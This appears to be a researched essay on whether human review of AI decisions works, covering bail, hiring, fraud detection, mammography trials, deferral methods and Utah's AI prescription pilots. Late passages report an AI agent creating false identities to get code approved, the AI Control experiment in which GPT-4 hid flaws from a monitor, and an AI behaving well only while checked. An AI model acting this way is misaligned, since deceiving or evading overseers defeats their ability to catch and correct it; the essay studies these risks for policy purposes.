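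Unfortunately, people tend to see exceptions where there are none. Most of the bail judges Angelova and her colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm, even though they had facts it lacked. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Their discretion added a bias that they would have avoided by following the score.

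A stricter rule might keep the benefit by letting reviewers overrule the system only because of a specific fact it didn't have, and requiring them to record that fact. An auditor could later check whether these overrides had turned out well. But the recorded reasons may not be the real ones. In the trial with the farming cooperative, analysts repeated the AI agent's arguments but seldom mentioned the agent, and judges might just as easily leave out what had influenced them.

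### Can reviewers prevent discrimination?

Lawmakers also expect reviewers to notice when an AI discriminates. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from an AI that discriminated and others with advice from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

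Professionals overseeing an AI system were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to overrule an AI.

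The result is unsurprising, because discrimination is often invisible in a single case. Suppose an AI recommends 50 of every 100 qualified men for interview but only 40 of every 100 equally qualified women. A reviewer who reads one woman's rejection will see a plausible decision about a borderline candidate, since the AI also rejects half of the qualified men. Someone who compares the totals for a few thousand applicants will easily see the difference. The experiment is good evidence against relying on case-by-case review to prevent discrimination, but it is weak evidence about reviewers who can see those totals. It also suggests that making the AI fairer helps more than asking people to correct it.

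### Errors that repeat at scale

An error in how software applies a rule affects everybody, not just one official's cases, and it can spread before anyone notices. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) that the software made 40,195 fraud findings on its own, and 85% were wrong.

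The same example shows how little a reviewer may achieve. Staff had some part in another 22,589 findings of fraud, and 44% of those were wrong. Staff may have reduced errors, or they may have handled easier cases. Either way, they approved thousands of false accusations. Reviewers who see one case at a time can't easily notice a repeated error, and few participants in the heart-sound experiment mentioned that the AI was failing.

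An audit is better suited than case-by-case review to finding repeated errors. If a fault makes 5% of decisions wrong, a random sample of 400 will contain about 20 examples, enough for a careful auditor to see what they have in common. Case-by-case review therefore seems unnecessary.

But an audit comes after the decisions have taken effect, when someone falsely accused of fraud may already have lost their home. Mandatory review also limits how many decisions an agency can make. If each of the 40,195 accusations had required an hour of someone's time, Michigan would have needed about 20 staff working for a year. The agency would have had to pay for them or accuse fewer people. This limit can reduce harm even if the reviewers never catch an error, but review delays correct decisions just as much, including those that give people money they need.

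### Keeping control until AI has earned trust

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is a diplomatic goal rather than a legal duty, and Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

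The case for keeping control is that people may misjudge whether an AI system is trustworthy, and if they hand control to an unsafe one, they may be unable to take it back. If they keep control of a safe system, they lose some speed and accuracy but can still hand over control later. The AI agent that created false identities to get its code approved shows that a system can work against the people overseeing it. Developers can't yet rule this out by testing, so it makes sense to wait for better evidence before handing over control, even if today's systems usually make good decisions.

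This argument supports human control, but approving each decision may not give a person control. The testers who worked with Claude Code had the formal power to refuse any command, yet they approved most of the dangerous ones. Requiring review "until AI is trustworthy" can also make the requirement permanent if nobody specifies what evidence would be enough.

Control can instead mean the power to set an AI's limits, inspect its work, and change or withdraw it. Article 14 distinguishes between the ability to stop a system and the ability to override its output. Stopping a system may do harm, for example in a hospital that depends on it. This kind of control also requires people who can do the work when the system is off, and Bainbridge warned that automation deprives them of the practice they need.

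On this understanding, Britain's two positions are compatible. The government can let organisations automate more individual decisions and still insist that people keep control of the systems that make them. It would then have to show who has that control and whether they can use it in time.

### Green's survey and his alternative

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight guidance documents, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about risk assessment in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by their main requirement.

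| Central demand | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by automation | 20 | The GDPR |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | A Canadian directive that a human must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A Washington State law on facial recognition |

Green argues mainly that the evidence doesn't support any of these demands. An agency can avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. People who do have discretion tend to use it badly. London police, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

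The policies that call for "meaningful" input don't define it precisely. They suggest reviewers should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works, and consider all relevant information. Green doubts that any of this is enough. Most judges can already overrule risk scores, and explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Risk scores also lead people to give risk more weight in their decisions, often without realizing it.

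Some guidance may encourage bad overrides. European and British regulators have warned that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. An organisation could respond by expecting its reviewers to disagree more. If a system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 decisions and reviewers overrule 100, at least 80 of those overrides will replace a correct decision.

Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them. Agencies can also use human oversight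 to deflect criticism of algorithms they promote. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as only a "second opinion" when critics raised concerns.

He proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before adopting it. It would first have to show that the use should not be banned outright, as he thinks police facial recognition should be. It would then assess how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the algorithm could decide mostly or entirely alone. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide without it.

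In all other cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that they did better with the algorithm. Developers could begin with cheap experiments on members of the public, then test professionals in simulations. If the results were good enough, the agency could start using the algorithm and monitor what happened. It would also have to publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires similar approval from its city council for surveillance technology.

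Later research strengthens the case for testing. Vaccaro and her colleagues pooled experiments whose results varied so widely that an agency can't safely assume review will either work or fail in its own offices.

Green's default is harder to defend. When nobody has tested how well people decide with the algorithm's help, his proposal usually leaves the decision to people alone, without requiring the agency to show how well they decide. Suppose caseworkers are wrong 15% of the time, and would be wrong 10% of the time with an algorithm. An agency that couldn't afford the experiments would have to keep the higher error rate. It would be fairer to compare people alone, the algorithm alone and the two together, and to put the same burden of proof on each. Public approval would not solve this problem, because it can make a decision legitimate without making it accurate.

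### Which arguments depend on accurate reviewers?

If an agency runs such a test and finds that its reviewers make decisions less accurate, it can no longer justify using them by saying they might notice unusual facts or prevent discrimination, because both arguments depend on review improving decisions.

The argument from scale still partly holds, because review limits how many people a faulty system can harm before someone discovers the fault. The argument for keeping control also doesn't depend on accuracy in individual cases, but it requires people who can recognise that a whole system is failing and stop it.

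Of the reasons to require human review, the right to a hearing and the need for someone to answer for a decision depend least on accuracy. Both still require real work from the reviewer. An official who hears someone out must have the time to listen and the power to change the result. If ProPublica's account is right, the Cigna doctors gave patients neither a hearing nor a considered decision that anyone could defend.

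Crootof, Kaminski and Price therefore urge lawmakers to decide what the human is for before requiring one. They distinguish nine roles. Besides correcting errors, a person might, for example, take over in an emergency, bear responsibility, help users deal with the system, or keep a job that automation would remove. These roles need different working conditions, and some of them conflict. A reviewer meant to slow a system down will do badly if judged by productivity targets, and one who must clear hundreds of cases a day can't give each applicant a hearing.

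A law that requires only "human oversight" lets the organisation choose the cheapest role for its reviewers. If lawmakers want people to have a hearing, they can require a conversation, a reasoned answer and an official with the power to change the decision. To reduce errors, they can require the organisation to measure how often its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes and how often they overturn correct decisions, and let it drop the review if it does more harm than good.

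## Which ways of organising human review have improved outcomes?

An organisation whose reviewers make decisions worse can change which cases they see, when they see the AI's answer, or how long the review lasts, instead of removing them. Several such designs have some support, ranging from a large randomised trial for some to little more than expert advice for others.

### Sending reviewers only some of the cases

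In "learning to defer", software decides for each case whether the AI or a person should handle it. It estimates the AI's chance of being right on that case, *a*, and the reviewer's chance, *r*, which it learns from the reviewer's past answers to similar cases. If a review costs *k* times as much as an error, the reviewer should get the case when

r − k > a

The table applies this rule to ten invented benefit applications, with *k* at 0.05.

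| Application | AI's chance of being right | Reviewer's chance of being right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 (each) | 95% | 90% | AI |
| 7 | 70% | 60% | AI |
| 8 | 65% | 90% | Reviewer |
| 9 | 60% | 85% | Reviewer |
| 10 | 55% | 80% | Reviewer |

The AI alone would get 8.2 of the ten applications right on average, and the reviewer alone 8.55. Together they get 8.95 right, with only three reviews. The AI is unsure about application 7, but the reviewer is even less likely to get it right, so sending it to a person would lower the total to 8.85. Many organisations send people every case below a confidence threshold, without considering whether the person would do better.

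*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a method of this kind on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The method chose experts who were right substantially more often than those chosen by a simple rule, which used the AI when its confidence was at least 50% and otherwise picked an expert at random. But the researchers simulated the experts by taking recorded human labels and adding errors outside each expert's speciality, so the test did not include the effects of people getting tired or changing their minds.

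In an experiment with 196 live participants, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023, *Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people performed better and were more satisfied with the task when an AI delegated cases to them. Shi and colleagues found with their 260 combinations that choosing between human and AI answers brought little or no gain on harder questions. The method works only when people are better than the AI on some cases and there is a reliable way to recognise those cases.

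The rule goes wrong when the AI is confident but mistaken. Suppose one of the first six applications is unusual, and the AI reports 95% confidence but has only a 20% chance of being right. The rule still gives the case to the AI, and the expected number of right decisions falls from 8.95 to 8.2. The reviewer might have noticed the mistake but never sees the application. Sending reviewers a random sample of the cases where the AI is confident would reveal such a fault if it recurs.

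The reviewer's chance of being right can also change. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis assumes a fixed mix of cases and does not cover changes in experts' behaviour. Deferral may itself change how experts behave, because people who used to see every case now see only the hard ones.

Reviewers may prefer checking selected cases to checking everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants in four small workshops 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. According to Wharton Human AI Research, the economist Alex Moehring suggests fully automating the decisions an AI is confident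 about. In his study, hundreds of radiologists did about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them.

### Sorting mammograms by risk

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence for dividing the work. Sweden normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher. A person still looked at every mammogram, including those the software scored far too low or too high.

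The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and that the number of readings was 44% lower with AI.

The trial followed the women for two years and counted "interval cancers", those diagnosed soon after a clear screening result, because finding more cancers at screening is less useful if interval cancers remain just as common. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

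| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The breast cancer screening trial set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it showed this. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presented the result as "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial but may not hold more widely.

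The larger share of cancers found at screening is less likely to be due to chance. Radiologists with AI found roughly 75 more cancers than the other group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

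MASAI also tested the risk scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It had no group in which the AI decided alone. The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can replace two without it for most women, but it doesn't show that the radiologist improved on the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which did test the AI alone. The AI detected 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, and one radiologist plus the AI detected 4% more. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

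Radiologists' total workload may fall by less than 44%, because a radiologist spends only 30 to 60 seconds on a screening mammogram and has many other duties. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* calculated that even halving the readings would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload at Norwegian breast centres. Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found that sorting scans by risk consistently halves the work without reducing detection. They warn that replacing the second reader with AI may just create more disagreements for other radiologists to settle.

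### Planting known test cases

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so airports test them with "threat image projection" software, which inserts a stored image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software reveals that it was a test. If not, the software shows the screener what they missed. The airport learns what share of the test images each screener catches, and the screener gets regular feedback that real bags almost never provide.

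The best support for the effect on attention comes from the laboratory. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. A short burst of practice with common targets and feedback on each answer did work. People then kept finding more targets during a long stretch with rare targets and no feedback.

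The same experiments indicated that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report them but no worse at telling them from harmless objects. Making people more willing to report targets will therefore produce more false alarms. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, and planting errors raises a reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 70% and the false-override rate from 4% to 5%. Per 1,000 decisions, the reviewer catches 0.2 more errors and wrongly overrides ten more correct decisions. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 50 times as much harm as a wrong override, which is true when the error is missing a bomb on an aircraft but not for most errors in moderating posts.

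Planting enough errors also takes work. To make one case in 20 an error, the organisation would have to add about 52 planted cases to every 1,000 real ones. Measuring a catch rate requires fewer planted cases in total, but more than a manager might expect. If a reviewer catches 70 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 61% to 79%, so a few misses in one month are weak evidence that the reviewer's attention is declining.

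### Judging first, and letting someone else break the tie

Early evidence for making people decide before they see the AI's answer was promising. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, including making them wait for the AI's suggestion. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people liked the most effective designs least.

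In an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, Fogliato and colleagues (2022, *Who Goes First?*) found that those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The drawback seems to be that recording an answer made them more stubborn without making them better at recognising the AI's mistakes. In the later heart-sound experiment, people who judged first abandoned right answers instead. In both experiments, the problem arose when people had to choose between their own answer and the AI's.

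In a "hybrid confirmation tree", one person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with ordinary AI advice, using more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The ten datasets covered topics including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfakes and predictions of rearrest. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points.

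The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The AI was right in most of these, but people who saw its advice switched to the right answer only 34% of the time. The second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, chose the right answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their right answer 80% of the time, while the second person chose the right answer only 47% of the time, probably because cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too.

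These averages are enough to estimate how each arrangement compares with using the AI alone, which was right 77% of the time.

| Per 100 cases | AI errors corrected | Right AI answers spoiled | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person sees the AI's advice and decides | 10.4 | 13.9 | −3.5 |
| Second person breaks the tie | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0 |

By this rough estimate, the tree mostly stopped people from making the AI's decisions worse. It corrected about 27% of the AI's errors, compared with 45% when people saw the advice. An organisation that worries mainly about missed errors might reasonably prefer to show people the advice, even though overall accuracy was lower that way.

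The tree also needed a second person to break ties in 22% to 49% of cases. Berger and colleagues found that a weak tie-breaker made results worse than ordinary advice, so this person should be good at the task. With a tie-breaker of average ability, the weakest third of participants gained 9.3 points and the strongest third gained 2.1. A hospital could therefore let junior staff judge first and keep senior staff for the disagreements.

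Berger and colleagues calculated these results by recombining answers from earlier experiments. In those experiments, no second person checked the participants' work, so the results can't show whether first reviewers would try less hard if they knew a second check would follow, as some nurses did.

Some hospitals have tried a similar separation with patients. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a British study in which radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's opinion. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, two or three senior readers reviewed her mammogram with the suspicious areas marked. The AI's opinion could trigger this extra review but could not cancel a radiologist's recall.

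### Practising without the AI

Reviewers can also occasionally work without the AI to keep the skills they need to judge it. Wharton Human AI Research recommends this, though not on the basis of a test. The fall in unaided detection among Polish colonoscopy doctors suggests why practice might be needed, but does not show that it would help.

Aviation has more experience with the problem. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising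 that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their thoughts wander while the automation flew tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

If reviewers resemble these pilots, their occasional unaided work should focus on judgement and diagnosis rather than routine steps. But the study compared pilots with different habits and did not test a practice schedule.

When the AI is good, practising without it on real cases can worsen results. Sánchez reports a randomised trial of colonoscopy in which doctors found growths in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not. If doctors like these switched the software off for one examination in ten, they would find growths in about 1.4 fewer patients per 100. Practising on old cases with known outcomes avoids this harm and lets people learn whether they were right.

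### Reviewing less as evidence accumulates

A new system needs more checking than one with a long record, so an organisation can start with full review and reduce it in stages. Utah's acne pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, works this way. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, with reviews at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month and every case that involves a side effect or that the software passed to a clinician.

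To reach the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The conditions are sensible, but small numbers limit what they can establish. If an error occurs in a share *q* of decisions, the chance of seeing at least one among *n* randomly chosen cases is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An error that occurs once in 200 decisions has a 39% chance of appearing at least once in the first 100 patients and a 92% chance in the first 500. The chance reaches 95% at 598 patients. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as covering roughly the *next* 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600 and the chance to 95%.

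| How often the error occurs | Cases needed if the reviewer recognises every error | Cases needed if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 50 decisions | 149 | 299 |
| Once in 200 decisions | 598 | 1,197 |
| Once in 1,000 decisions | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The last column is probably more realistic, given how many errors reviewers miss. Sampling also slows detection. If physicians check 10% of prescriptions, the software will have written about 5,980 by the time they have checked 598, and about 30 patients will have received a wrong prescription. That may be acceptable for a mild acne cream, but not for a drug that can cause birth defects. Nolla's software prescribes only topical treatments.

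Agreement with physicians is a weaker measure than it seems. Software with a true agreement rate of 92% still has about an 18% chance of agreeing with physicians in at least 95 of 100 cases. Physicians who see the AI's prescription before they judge it may also go along with it.

The agreement rate in Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions, depends on how agreement is counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the software recommended in the first five months. When a physician disagreed, a second one reviewed the case, and counting agreement by either physician raises the rate to 97%. The higher figure is biased because no second physician reviewed the renewals the first had approved. Only the 97% figure would pass the acne pilot's 95% test. Doctronic's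 own physicians did the reviews, and the state has begun an independent review.

The physicians also considered 31% of the software's refusals, or about 9% of all cases, too cautious. Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help many patients, but it would make the earlier reviews less informative, because the physicians had assessed a more cautious version. A fair rule would require full review again for the kinds of case that a change affects.

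Doctronic's taper is longer. After the first 250 patients, physicians review renewals for another 1,000, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they recognise every error, they will almost certainly see a type of error that occurs once in 200 cases.

### Which designs have faced an adversary?

Most of these results concern unintentional errors. In cancer screening, nobody is trying to manipulate the risk score, and patients with acne have little reason to deceive a prescribing system. Neither MASAI nor the Utah pilots were designed to test deliberate attacks, and the evidence for unaided practice doesn't address them either.

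Researchers have tested attacks on deferral only in simulations. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil and colleagues, 2025) showed that small changes to an input can send a case to the wrong decision-maker. An attacker who can make the AI confident no longer has to deceive the reviewer, because the AI keeps the case. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) tested a related design in which GPT-4 was the adversary and tried to hide deliberate flaws in computer code. A weaker but trusted model picked out the most suspicious programs, and a small amount of human review went to those. This made it much harder for GPT-4 to get a flaw through. However, the researchers assumed that the human reviewers would recognise any flaw in a program they examined, and that assumption most needs testing.

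Planted test cases have a poor record of helping reviewers catch people who try to evade detection, though the evidence is indirect. US airports were already inserting stored images of threats into X-ray scans in 2015, when ABC News reported leaked results of undercover tests. Government investigators had got mock weapons or explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. They hid some items on their bodies, so X-ray screeners were not responsible for every failure. Still, a high score on stored images shows only that screeners recognise the kinds of threat included in the test.

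Berger and colleagues' data include deepfakes and invented hotel reviews, but the people who made these were not trying to beat a hybrid confirmation tree. An attacker who knew about the tree could succeed by deceiving two people, even if the AI flagged the attack. At the rates in the earlier attack example (5% for the AI and 20% for a person), the tree would let through 5.6% of attacks, compared with 1% under veto-only review. A bank that adopts the tree for its accuracy should therefore not use it to release payments that its software has blocked, and would still need call-backs for large transfers.

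Tapered review gives a patient attacker, or an AI system that can tell when people are checking it, a reason to behave well until checks become rare. Reviewing a 10% sample will probably catch someone who makes many attempts, since there is about a 90% chance that a reviewer sees at least one of 22. It is much less likely to catch an attacker who needs only one large payment, because each attempt has only a 10% chance of being reviewed.
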